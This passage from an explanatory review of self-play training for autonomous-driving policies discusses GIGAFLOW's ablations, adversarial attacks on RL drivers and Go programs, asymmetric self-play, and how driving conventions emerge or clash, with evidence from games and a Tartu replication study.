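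Wei and colleagues let a self-play policy retry its failures in other driving styles, then measured how much this improved on ordinary further self-play in several kinds of traffic, using scenes chosen for their interactions. The gain was 10.0 points in traffic replayed from recordings, 8.8 among IDM cars and 8.7 among cars controlled by SMART, a traffic model learned from data. It was only 5.7 among cautious drivers from the same family of self-play policies. Self-play had evidently left more to improve in unfamiliar traffic, even though its drivers had trained in many styles. A billion more steps of several standard kinds of training changed the original policy's score in these scenes by less than half a point.

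One possible reason is that drivers from one training run come to share habits. Researchers can check for this with cross-play, which pairs a policy with partners it was not trained with. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* did this with policies trained from different random seeds, and also tested against replayed human trajectories. The improvements it reports held up in both tests. This is reassuring, but policies trained by the same method with the same reward are still much more like each other than like a person.

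### What GIGAFLOW's ablations compare

In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a system and measure what changes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran several, using 660 GPU-hours for each, about a third of the final run's compute.

Robustness depends most clearly on advantage filtering, which discards routine steps before each update. Without it, the policy's score levelled off substantially lower on CARLA's LAV routes, and the cars failed to reach up to 5% of their goals in time. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had expected filtering to speed up training, but not to change the final result. One explanation is that routine steps otherwise outweigh the rare ones that matter. The version without filtering also processed fewer than half as many steps in the same time, but more time would not have closed the gap if its score had really stopped rising.

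The other ablations concern variety. They removed

- the random disturbances to how vehicles move
- the differences in how vehicles respond to throttle and steering
- both of these together
- reward conditioning, which gives each driver its own reward weights as input
- reward randomization, which makes those weights differ between drivers.

For each version of the policy, the team added up the points missing from a perfect score on nuPlan, Waymax and the LAV routes. The final policy lost 6.2 + 0.84 + 1, or about 8 points, mostly on nuPlan, where some collisions were unavoidable. A feature that mattered mainly in rare emergencies might therefore hardly change the total. The ablation results appear only as bars without printed values, so they don't give each feature's exact effect.

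In every ablation, copies of the policy controlled the traffic and improved along with it, and some drivers were still impaired. The ablations therefore cannot show whether the robustness came from this co-learning, the variety of partners or the amount of driving.

The cars handled difficult merges better after more self-play. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After 10 billion, cars from the left lane sometimes managed to merge, and after 100 billion, every car did so reliably. In another test, where three streams of traffic merged without traffic lights, the cars needed a trillion steps to become reliable. But longer self-play also provides better partners, so even these results do not show whether the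 cars improved because they had more experience or because their partners were learning too.

To separate them, researchers would need to train several policies in the same simulator on the same amount of driving. One would learn among copies that improve with it, another among an equally varied set of fixed drivers, and a third among identical copies without impairments. In the nearest comparison, from *DriveZero*, self-play gave no consistent advantage over training one car among simpler traffic. CaRL also did well on nuPlan without self-play. Yet Xiaomi uses the self-play version for its real cars because, as *DriveZero* explains, replayed and rule-based traffic does not respond to a car as real drivers do. The nuPlan results do not show that this choice made the cars safer.

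Variety can even make a policy worse when the network is small and training is limited. Marvi and colleagues added a simplified form of GIGAFLOW's reward conditioning to their own self-play training, varying three reward weights. The share of cars that reached their goal without a collision fell from 99.29% to 94.70%, and in unfamiliar nuPlan scenes from 97.97% to 91.82%. They call this a "diversity tax" and attribute it to training one network for incompatible objectives. Their policy had about 780,000 parameters and trained for 1.5 billion steps, less than a six-hundredth of GIGAFLOW's experience. A larger network with more training may be able to learn many styles without losing skill, but nobody has tested how large a network or how much training that would take.

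In the same study, rewarding some cars for confusing their neighbours worked about as well with a quarter of the cars (99.40%) as with half (99.41%). With three quarters, the score dropped to 99.04% and varied much more between runs. So a minority of difficult partners may be enough, which fits GIGAFLOW's choice to impair only a small share of its drivers.

### A partner that seeks a crash

There appears to be no published attack on a driver trained by self-play at GIGAFLOW's scale. Researchers have attacked other drivers trained by reinforcement learning. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) used PPO to train surrounding cars to make one such driver fail. That driver had learned among rule-based cars, so its weaknesses may differ from those of a self-play driver.

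A successful attack depends largely on good timing. *Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025) points out that opportunities to cause a failure are rare and depend on the situation. Its attacker first imitates examples of successful attacks and then improves by reinforcement learning, and it caused more collisions than earlier methods. GIGAFLOW's randomly timed braking does not provide this kind of pressure.

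Some attacks alter what the driver perceives instead of using another car. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes earlier work in which small, carefully chosen changes to a driver's observations made it take completely different actions. The paper's own method trains a driver against an explicit adversary to make it more resistant. Self-play among cars offers no particular protection against such attacks, because the other cars never tamper with a driver's observations.

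Rowe and colleagues tested camera-based driving policies in scenes where the surrounding cars tried to cause collisions. They noticed that DrivoR, a rival policy trained by imitation, tended to drive fast and so outran some of its attackers. Its speed helped by accident, so surviving these scenes does not prove skill at handling hostile drivers.

### How trained opponents beat self-play Go programs

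The robustness of self-play has been tested more thoroughly in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. They kept KataGo fixed while the opponent played against it repeatedly, and trained the opponent only on the opponent's own moves. The opponent could query KataGo's network to see how it would respond to a position, but had no access to its weights.

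The best attacker in "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" was trained with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is superhuman. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

Human amateurs could beat the attacker, but it beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. An expert player on the team learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

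As far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited this weakness, though enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. KataGo had also played an enormous number of games against itself. Its good record against copies of itself and ordinary opponents therefore did not show how well it would play against a trained attacker.

Nor was the weakness easy to repair. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

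- **Practising the known attack.** KataGo's developers added positions from the ring attack to its training. The original attacker then stopped winning, but after further training it won up to 92% of games with a slight variation. This took 8% of the computation used for the defence.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, the program learned to beat every earlier attacker. A newly trained one still won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, with less than 5% of the program's training computation.
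- **A different kind of neural network.** Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program with a vision transformer in place of the usual convolutional network. The ring attack beat that too.

The last result makes it unlikely that the network design caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself did. A program that only plays against an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way may never explore the positions in which both are wrong.

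### From Go to the road

Some features of driving should make an attack easier than in Go. Driving is not zero-sum, so self-play lacks even the theoretical protection against exploitation that it has in Go. A Go attacker can only place a stone or pass, but an attacking car can vary its speed and position continuously. KataGo also searches before it moves, while the GIGAFLOW driver has neither search nor memory.

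Other differences favour the driver. A driver can often escape danger by braking, whereas KataGo cannot undo its mistake once the ring is lost. The ring attack takes many moves to prepare, while an attacker on the road has only a few seconds and is limited by the laws of motion. GIGAFLOW's training partners were also more varied. KataGo trained against an identical opponent, but GIGAFLOW's partners had different priorities and vehicles, and some braked without warning. If sameness caused KataGo's weakness, this variety may have helped, though all the partners used the same network.

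A fair test would also have to exclude crashes that no driver in the same position could have avoided. An attacker in Go has to win by legal moves, but an attacking car can ram another one, and no driving skill can always prevent that.

If such a test took the same share of computation as the attack on KataGo, it would need only about 270 GPU-hours, or a day and a half on the machine that trained GIGAFLOW. Until someone runs it, the Go results are a good reason not to assume the driver would withstand a hostile partner, but they do not show that it would fail.

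An attack matters even if hostile drivers are rare. The ring trick was simple enough for a person to learn, so someone might occasionally trigger a similar weakness in a driving policy by accident, and a large fleet would give this many chances to happen.

### Asymmetric self-play

*Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, by Chris Zhang and colleagues at the self-driving company Waabi, uses an explicit adversary during training. They argue that ordinary self-play becomes uneventful as the drivers grow equally capable and learn to cooperate. They therefore train a teacher policy to create fair but difficult scenes, in which a student policy crashes but the teacher, in the student's place, does not.

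Each scene runs twice from the same start. In one run, the teacher drives a few randomly chosen cars and the student drives the rest. In the other, the teacher drives everyone. Their rewards are

$$R_{\text{teacher}} = C_{\text{student}} - C_{\text{teacher}} + \beta\,(L_1 + L_2), \qquad R_{\text{student}} = -C_{\text{student}} + \beta L_1$$

Here $C_{\text{student}}$ is the number of student-driven cars that crash in the first run, and $C_{\text{teacher}}$ is the number of cars that crash in the second. $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the log-likelihoods of the two runs under recorded human driving, so a higher value means more realistic traffic. The constant β sets how much realism counts. (The paper prints the likelihood with the opposite sign, which must be a slip, since that would reward unrealistic driving.)

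Suppose the teacher cuts in front of one student-driven car. If the student crashes and the teacher then avoids crashing in the same cut-in, the teacher earns 1 point, apart from the realism terms. If both crash, it earns 1 − 1 = 0, so it gains nothing from an impossible scene. It also earns nothing if the student gets through safely.

The teacher could still exploit its objective by cutting in sharply on the student and gently on itself. To prevent this, the attacking cars' actions from one run are replayed in the other, so that student and teacher face the same manoeuvre. The teacher is also split into an attacker and a demonstrator, and the demonstrator has the same kind of network as the student, so it cannot rely on coordination with the attacker that the student could not learn.

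They prove that if neither the teacher nor the student can improve further, the student will pass every solvable scene that has a reasonably realistic solution. If the teacher had found such a solution and the student still crashed, the student could get more reward by copying the teacher, so training would not have settled. How realistic the solution must be depends on β. With β = 0.5, the student may still fail a scene if the failure is more than about 7.4 times as likely in human driving as any solution. The proof assumes that policies can represent any behaviour, but real networks cannot.

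Zhang and colleagues trained on recordings of highway traffic and tested on over 100 hand-designed emergencies, such as aggressive cut-ins and hard braking.

| Training method | Collisions in emergencies | Collisions in ordinary highway traffic | Average distance from where the recorded person ended up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 40.41% | 1.88% | 5.70 m |
| Ordinary self-play | 13.65% | 0.99% | 20.2 m |
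| Adversarial scenes | 12.65% | 1.42% | 5.80 m |
| Asymmetric self-play | 8.16% | 0.00% | 5.76 m |

Asymmetric self-play had the fewest collisions in both settings while staying almost as close to human driving as imitation. But the emergency set is small, and the ordinary self-play in this comparison was far smaller in scale and less varied than GIGAFLOW. Unlike the asymmetric method, it also had no human data to keep it realistic. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a teacher would improve a driver with a trillion steps of experience.

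The ablations show why the teacher has to be required to solve its own scenes. Without this requirement, the student collided in only 2.14% of emergencies, compared with 8.78% for the full method in the same set of experiments, so it would have ranked as the better driver in a test made up only of emergencies. But its collisions in ordinary traffic rose from zero to 1.75%, because it had become so cautious that it made extreme and unnecessary evasive manoeuvres.

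A trained teacher can also create scenes for drivers it was not trained with. The researchers used it to produce training data for two driving systems with simulated laser sensors. After training on ordinary highway data, one system crashed in 58.3% of the emergencies. With the teacher's scenes, it crashed in none and completed 92.6%, compared with 83.1% after training on scenes from the adversarial method. The other system also stopped crashing but became much slower, covering about 300 metres in ordinary highway scenes, down from 460.

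Later methods adapt the idea. *Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a teacher that adjusts the surrounding traffic to a chosen difficulty and to the student's performance. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses self-play for the traffic and selects the recorded scenes the policy can learn most from.

Zhang and colleagues scripted their emergencies, so they did not test the student against an attacker that adapts to it. Another of their experiments comes closer. While the student kept learning, the teacher's success stayed roughly flat, because the student fixed its weaknesses about as fast as the teacher found them. When the researchers froze the student, the teacher kept finding more scenes that it could solve and the student could not. This resembles the attack on KataGo, in which a fixed policy also faced an opponent that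 kept learning and improving.

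## Driving conventions that emerge and those that do not

Two careful drivers can collide without either being hostile, because each follows a different rule that works well among drivers who share it.

Suppose two populations of drivers learn separately to handle the earlier two-car merge. In one population the car on the right goes first, and in the other the car on the left does. Within either population, one car always goes and the other yields, so each driver earns 2 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 1.5. When a driver from one population meets a driver from the other, both go and crash (−10) if the right-first driver is on the right, and both yield and neither moves (0) if it is on the left. The mixed pair averages −5, however skilled the two drivers are.

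A driver that keeps to its own rule and meets drivers following the other rule with probability ε earns 1.5 − 6.5ε on average, which falls to zero when 23% of its partners follow the other rule. Real traffic is less dangerous than this table implies because drivers can see each other coming. If both notice the clash in time and brake, they stop instead of crashing, and the mixed pair averages 0. Clashing conventions may therefore cause hesitation and blocked junctions more often than collisions.

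### Why two-player zero-sum games escape the problem

In a two-player zero-sum game, programs from separate training runs can meet without this risk. Let *v* be the first player's payoff when both play optimally. An optimal strategy for the first player guarantees at least *v* against any opponent, and an optimal strategy for the second player holds any opponent to at most *v*. Both guarantees still apply when the two players come from different runs, so the result is again *v*. In the merge game, both conventions also give the same payoff of 1.5, but nothing guarantees that payoff against a driver from another run.

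*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) defines a convention as one of several possible equilibria in a game where players need to coordinate. Training in simulation will find one equilibrium, but the people the program later joins may follow a different one.

Human mistakes also have different effects in competitive and cooperative games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) gives a small example. In the competitive game, a program that plans for its opponent's best reply expects 3 points, but it gets 7 if a human opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, a program that counts on its partner's best choice expects 8 points, but it gets 1, the worst result in that game, if the partner blunders.

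Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that in games involving cooperation, self-play alone does not guarantee good results with people, even with infinite computing power and memory. Many ways of cooperating may work, and people may use only a few of them. If that applies to driving, GIGAFLOW's trillion steps of self-play made its drivers very good at following the conventions they had settled on, but those conventions need not match people's.

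### Separate training runs can learn clashing rules

Lerer and Peysakhovich produced such a clash in a toy traffic game. Ten agents moved around a grid, each observing only its surroundings. They earned +1 for every goal they reached, −5 for hitting another agent and −0.1 for hitting a wall. The researchers phased in the collision penalty over the first half of training, because otherwise the agents could get stuck never moving. Across 20 training runs, the agents learned to drive on the left in some and on the right in others. An agent did well with agents from its own run but earned less when placed among nine that drove on the other side. Including just 20 recorded actions from the other group in a new agent's training was enough for it to learn that group's side.

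Self-play can also miss a convention altogether. In another of their games, two agents could collect plants worth 1 point each or step on a stag at the same moment for 5 points each, but an agent that stepped on the stag alone earned nothing. Agents trained by ordinary self-play did not learn to hunt together in any run, because hunting earns few points until the partner has learned to hunt too. Courtesies on the road that benefit a driver only when others return them could be hard to discover for the same reason.

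The board game Diplomacy gives stronger evidence, because the programs involved were expert players. Seven players compete for control of a map of Europe, and in the "no-press" version they cannot talk. An attack often needs support from another player, whose order must match it exactly. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, it averaged 78% against top human players. (This did not make it unbeatable, since the guarantee requires fully converged training. An opponent trained only to exploit DORA won 90.5% of its games.)

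With seven equally good players, each would score 14.3% on average. The results for one program among six copies of another were:

| Single program | Six copies of | Score of the single program |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, which learned from human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

The two DORA runs differed only in their random seed, yet each did badly among copies of the other. Seven-player Diplomacy is also zero-sum, so chess and Go programs avoid this problem because their games are both zero-sum and limited to two players. Skill can make up for some of the mismatch. DORA scored 22.8% among six copies of DipNet, an older and weaker program that had learned from human games.

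Hanabi is a fully cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give a limited supply of hints about colour or number. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used one self-play method to train 12 programs with different random seeds and slightly different networks. The programs averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves and 2.52 when playing with each other. In one bad pairing, one program used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

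The remedy, other-play, needs no human data. During training, each copy of the program observes the game with the colours relabelled at random, so a rule that depends on one particular colour no longer works. This raised the average score between separately trained programs from 2.52 to 15.32. When the programs were also trained to predict whether each card is playable, the average was 22.07 with other-play and 17.65 without it.

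In the merge example, other-play would show each driver the road either as it is or mirrored, chosen at random and independently for each driver. Two drivers who let the car on the right go first would then agree half the time and clash half the time, for an average of (1.5 − 5)/2 = −1.75. "The car ahead goes first" would still earn 1.5, because mirroring doesn't change who is ahead. GIGAFLOW also mirrors its maps, but for all drivers in a world at once. The drivers therefore always agree about left and right, so mirroring doesn't penalize a rule that depends on the side.

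### Playing with people

People may be easier partners than other programs, because they notice what their partner is doing and adjust. Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and work together to make and deliver onion soup. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a model of human play.

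Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one program. The program trained with a model of human play earned significantly more than those trained only with other programs. The difference was smaller than in simulation, which they suspect is because people learned to work around the self-play programs' habits.

In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually relied on everyone walking in one direction and kept colliding with the human until the human gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and waited for the person to deliver soup from it while the person was filling the other. The agents could cook well but did not adapt to a partner with different habits. This wastes a few seconds in a kitchen, but a driver needs to adapt to other drivers' habits before a collision.

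Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game of Hanabi with an other-play program and one with a self-play program. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play program and 9.15 with the self-play one. The self-play program did much better with programs that differed from it only in their random seed, scoring 20.99. So programs trained by the same method can play well together and still play in a way that people find hard to follow.

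That weakens a common check in driving research, described earlier, in which researchers put policies from separate training runs on the same road to see whether they clash. Policies that clash with each other are unlikely to be compatible with people, but the absence of clashes is only weak evidence of compatibility.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four *Overcooked* programs with 25 people and found that people, too, followed several conventions. One program had learned several conventions in training. In one kitchen, it was the only program to score higher with people than an expert human partner did, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). A human-compatible driver presumably also needs to cope with several local customs and with people who break them.

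Carroll and colleagues also consider whether their results came from training a separate program for each kitchen, since each could learn habits that suited only that layout. A program that had to work in any kitchen might need more general rules, perhaps the same ones people use. They suggest that training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

GIGAFLOW comes fairly close to that experiment. Its training is so varied that drivers can hardly memorize a separate rule for each junction, and a rule that required every neighbour to cooperate would often fail. This is a good reason to expect the drivers' conventions to be more flexible than those of the self-play cooks. But a flexible convention can still differ from the human one. For example, "the car that will get there first goes first" is a sensible general rule, but it conflicts with the law wherever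 a side road meets a main road.

### Conventions in GIGAFLOW's reward and maps

Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) argue that pure self-play can produce "alien" conventions. A policy rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. They think GIGAFLOW avoids this because its designers specified much of the desired behaviour by hand, with nine individually tuned reward terms and extensive randomization.

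The count of nine matches the formula in Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' paper. "Individually tuned" may overstate the precision, because GIGAFLOW draws most of the weights at random from wide ranges, though somebody still had to choose the terms and the ranges. Cornelisse and colleagues have an interest in this criticism because they are proposing an alternative method, but one of them, Eugene Vinitsky, is also an author of the GIGAFLOW paper.

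GIGAFLOW's human-like habits can be sorted by whether anything in the reward or map calls for them.

| Habit | In the reward or map? |
|---|---|
| Driving on the correct side | Yes: the map gives each lane's direction, and the reward penalizes driving against it |
| Keeping to a lane | Yes: a reward for staying near the centre |
| Stopping at red lights | Yes: a penalty for crossing the line |
| Braking and turning smoothly | Yes: a penalty for high acceleration and jerk |
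| Turning around by going forwards, for example around the block | Partly: a penalty for reversing |
| Taking turns where lanes merge | No |
| Waiting for a gap before turning across oncoming traffic | No |
| Deciding who goes first at a junction without signals | No |
| Passing a vehicle that has stopped in the road | No |

In the toy traffic game, nothing favoured left or right, so different runs could settle on different sides. In GIGAFLOW, the map specified lane directions before training began, so self-play did not discover the convention of driving on the correct side. Using the map this way is sensible engineering, since a real car would also have one.

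The habits that nobody specified are more impressive. As training progressed, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues saw drivers take turns in zipper merges, get through crowded roundabouts, resolve occasional gridlock and make multi-point turns to avoid an accident. In one staged test, the driver turned left when an oncoming car yielded and waited when it did not. Reacting to what the other car does gives a driver some protection against mismatched conventions, because it doesn't have to guess which convention the other car follows.

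These examples show that the drivers can agree on who goes first, but not that they choose the order people would. The benchmarks hardly test this. CARLA's results list collisions, red lights, stop signs and several other infractions, but not failures to give way. nuPlan and Waymax don't measure these failures either, though nuPlan penalizes near-collisions. A driver could therefore repeatedly take another's right of way without losing points, as long as the other car braked early enough.

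It is unclear whether GIGAFLOW's reward covers stop signs, but the CARLA results suggest that training taught the driver to stop. The driver ran at most 0.03 stop signs per kilometre, and without an incentive to stop at empty junctions it would presumably have run most of them. Either the reward included stop signs, or the team presented them to the driver as something it had already trained on, such as a red light.

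### A smaller version of GIGAFLOW in Tartu

The most detailed test of which traffic rules emerge comes from the University of Tartu in Estonia. In August 2026, Sisask and colleagues described policies they had trained in much the same way as GIGAFLOW. They hope eventually to use these policies on a real car in Tartu, so they tested whether the broad approach would serve that purpose and did not try to match GIGAFLOW's scores. They examined its failures by hand.

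They used PufferDrive, an open simulator and training library, and made many changes:

| | GIGAFLOW | Tartu study |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Variants of eight synthetic towns, 136 km of lanes | The city of Tartu, 436 km of lanes |
| Traffic in each world | Up to 150 road users on a whole map | 32 vehicles in a 200 × 200 m area, a tenth of them parked, plus up to 48 stationary ones |
| Pedestrians | Controlled by the policy | Follow fixed paths |
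| Length of an episode | Up to 6 minutes | 20 to 40 seconds |
| Time between decisions | 0.3 s | 0.1 s |
| Neighbours observed | 20 within 200 m | 63 within 100 m |
| Episodes with all traffic lights off | 20% | 50% |
| Network parameters | About 6 million | About 0.6 million |
| Driving experience | 9,500 years | 630 years for one policy, 57 for the other |

The policy with 630 years of experience uses a Deep Sets network, which summarizes the neighbours as GIGAFLOW's does but adds a memory. The policy with 57 years uses a Transformer, which can relate every observed object to every other but has no memory. It processes experience more slowly, so in the same number of days it collected about a 170th as much experience as GIGAFLOW. In preliminary experiments, larger networks made little difference.

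Some of the changes corrected the simulator. Early policies took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, so the team limited tyre grip. The hidden differences in how cars responded to the controls were also essential. Without them, the policies steered too much or too little, so they made no meaningful progress in CARLA.

### Few collisions and many violations

On the three sets of CARLA routes, the two Tartu policies scored between 17 and 30, compared with 92 to 99 for GIGAFLOW. The Transformer's detailed results show that collisions do not explain the difference. In each cell, the first figure is for the Transformer and the second is for GIGAFLOW.

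| Routes | Driving score | Vehicles hit per km | Red lights run per km | Stop signs run per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public testing | 29 / 93 | 0.02 / 0.07 | 2.20 / 0.01 | 0.73 / 0.00 |
| LAV | 17 / 99 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 3.66 / 0.00 | 2.13 / 0.00 |
| longest6 | 23 / 92 | 0.10 / 0.08 | 2.82 / 0.04 | 0.64 / 0.03 |

The Transformer hit other vehicles about as rarely as GIGAFLOW did. It lost most of its points by breaking rules and not finishing its routes. The Deep Sets policy was worse at basic driving, hitting up to 0.38 vehicles per kilometre and completing only 36% to 56% of its routes.

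How good the policy looks depends heavily on whether the test includes traffic rules. On Waymax, which doesn't count rule violations, the Transformer scored 96.35, below GIGAFLOW's 99.16 but above the 94.3 of the best earlier system in GIGAFLOW's comparison. The Waymax failures were mostly errors of control and judgement, such as driving too close to the edge of the road or leaving too little room when passing.

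The team reviewed many of the CARLA failures on video.

The red-light violations are less alarming than they look in the table. In about 84% of the 110 cases inspected, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. The Tartu simulator allows this, but CARLA counts it as a violation until the car is fully inside the junction. The other 16% came from the loophole in the reward described earlier, which lets the car drive around the stop line through the oncoming lane. If that share holds on all three sets of routes, the Transformer did this roughly 0.35 to 0.6 times per kilometre.

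The policy learned much of the purpose of a stop sign, which is to avoid conflicts, without learning the rule itself. There was no penalty for violating stop signs. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish them from yield signs, which are much more common there, so the team treated them all as yield signs. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations the team watched, there was no other vehicle that mattered to the car. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the required place. In the remaining 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

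The policies failed to complete routes either because they left the route (45% of scenarios) or because they became blocked (17%). They often left the route because stopped vehicles were in the way of the next waypoint. Some of the blocked cases were the standoffs with oncoming cars described earlier, and in others the car stopped halfway through a tight turn although it had room to finish. Sisask and colleagues suspect that such turns were unfamiliar, since their policies had never trained on CARLA's roads.

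The Transformer collided with 15 vehicles across the three sets of routes. Five collisions were side-swipes, three happened while it was overtaking in the oncoming lane, and three happened when another vehicle hit it from behind. Two came from failing to yield at a four-way stop, which is the clearest clash of conventions. In one of the remaining two, a CARLA car drove head-on into oncoming traffic, and in the other, the route began with the car already in a collision.

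### Who gives way

CARLA's score combines many things, so the team also built scenes on the map of Tartu to test individual rules. They used only the Transformer because they had to judge every scene by eye.

In the first test, a car started in the wrong lane for its next turn. In 127 of 128 scenes, it moved to the correct lane before turning. The map may partly explain this, because the simulator plans routes only along legal connections between lanes, and the waypoints follow those routes. Oddly, the car changed lanes almost immediately before right turns in about 90% of cases, but before left turns it waited until one to three seconds before the turn. A person driving behind would get very little warning. Neither the Tartu drivers nor GIGAFLOW's have turn signals, one of the main ways people tell each other what they are about to do.

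The next test comes closest to the merge game. In 63 scenes, one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another on a side road with a yield line. The team set their starting positions so that they would collide if neither changed speed. The same policy drove both cars, and they never collided. But the car on the main road gave way in 59% of scenes and the car on the side road in 41%. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five, so these data don't show that priority influenced who went first.

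The team then hid the yield lines from the drivers and ran the scenes again. The outcome changed in only one of the 63 scenes, where the side-road car gave way only when the line was hidden, the opposite of what a yielding rule would produce. The drivers clearly coordinate by something other than the painted line, perhaps by small differences in speed or distance, and it works every time between copies.

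If a person on the main road always took priority and the policy on the side road behaved as it did in these scenes, the person's average merge payoff would be 0.59 × (−10) + 0.41 × 2, or about −5.1. This is nearly the same as the average for the two populations that disagree about left and right. It is a worst case because it assumes neither driver reacts to the other. Still, the lack of collisions between copies of the policy does not show that it would avoid colliding with this person.

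The last test involved pedestrians. When someone stood waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped for them in 39% of 64 scenes. When the person was already walking across, the car

- stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of scenes
- drove across behind the person in 71%
- drove across in front of the person in 15%

Sisask and colleagues count both stopping for a pedestrian and passing behind one as yielding, for a total of 85%. A driving test would apply a stricter standard. Passing close behind someone is safe in the Tartu simulator because pedestrians follow fixed paths and never stop or turn back, but a real pedestrian who sees a car coming may do either. The policy adapted to the pedestrians it trained with, whose fixed paths are an unrealistic feature that GIGAFLOW's training does not share.

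### What reckless drivers do to careful ones

The Tartu team's collision figures imply that, compared with pairs in which neither driver had a collision weight below 0.1, pairs with one such driver crashed about 3.6 times as often and pairs with two crashed about 13 times as often.

When one driver had a low weight, the other's weight made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision depends on both drivers, so one careful driver has only a limited ability to prevent it. This matters for human compatibility because even a policy's most cautious setting may not make up for a partner's unexpected behavior.

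The effect is probably weaker in GIGAFLOW, where part of the collision penalty depends only on speed, so even a reckless driver has a reason to avoid a crash. In the Tartu study, the whole penalty, *C*(1 + 0.1*v*), shrinks with the weight *C*, where *v* is the speed in metres per second. A Tartu driver with a weight of 0.05 loses 0.1 points for a crash at 10 m/s, less than half of the 0.25 it earns at a waypoint. A driver with a weight below 0.5 can also keep driving after a collision, so some Tartu drivers had good reason to push through a crash.

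When the lane-position weight favoured a line up to 0.3 metres to one side of the centre, drivers kept close to that line, except where the road edge left too little room on the right. So reward conditioning produced different kinds of driver, even in a network a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's.

### What carries over to GIGAFLOW

The Tartu results do not show that GIGAFLOW would fail the same tests. Its network is ten times larger, its drivers have 15 to 170 times more experience, and it trains with impaired drivers, which have no equivalent in the Tartu traffic. GIGAFLOW ran almost no red lights or stop signs in CARLA, so at least some of the Tartu failures come from details of the reward or simulator. Larger networks made little difference in the Tartu team's preliminary experiments, but those experiments involved far less driving than GIGAFLOW's training.

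The separation between avoiding crashes and following rules does carry over. The Transformer hit vehicles about as rarely as GIGAFLOW did on the same routes, while paying no detectable attention to the lines that show who should yield. A low collision rate, including GIGAFLOW's own, therefore doesn't show that a self-play driver yields as people do.

There is also reason to doubt that more training would fix the yielding. GIGAFLOW's reward, like the Tartu one, contains nothing about right of way between two cars. Once the drivers have a reliable way of deciding who goes first, obeying the yield line would not increase their reward, and a single driver that began to obey it would clash with the rest. More training should make the existing convention more reliable. It could change the convention only if the convention kept failing where the line would have helped, for example when drivers cannot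 see each other until late. Neither simulator models blocked views, so such situations are largely missing from both.

Testing GIGAFLOW on the 63 yielding scenes would be an easy way to settle the question, but nobody appears to have published such a test. For now, the evidence on how well it follows driving conventions consists mostly of a realism score of 0.62 and examples chosen by its designers.

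Sisask and colleagues think they could improve their policies by training larger networks for longer or by teaching the traffic code explicitly. Some rules look easy to add: a penalty for driving through the junction itself on red would close the loophole in the oncoming lane, and another could discourage cars from passing people who are waiting to cross. Yielding is much harder to put into a formula, because it depends on who would have arrived first, how fast, and whether the other driver had to brake. The team has not found a general way to calculate whether a car yielded at a line, and suggests learning such habits from recorded human driving.

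## Holding self-play close to human driving

Self-play can use recordings of human driving only to supply the streets, starting positions and destinations, or also to influence how the policy drives between those points. Researchers began with the first approach, which produced competent policies that did not drive much like people.

### Self-play on recorded streets

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset holds more than 100,000 short traffic scenes. Each has a road map, objects such as stop signs and crosswalks, and the recorded trajectories of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulator that, like Nocturne, takes the map, starting positions and goals from each scene. A car's goal is the last position in its recorded trajectory.

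In their experiments, a car earned a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and nothing otherwise. It had to learn everything else by trial and error, including its path, its speed and when to give way. GIGAFLOW rewards cars for staying in their lanes, but this was hard to do in GPUDrive, which had no representation of lanes.

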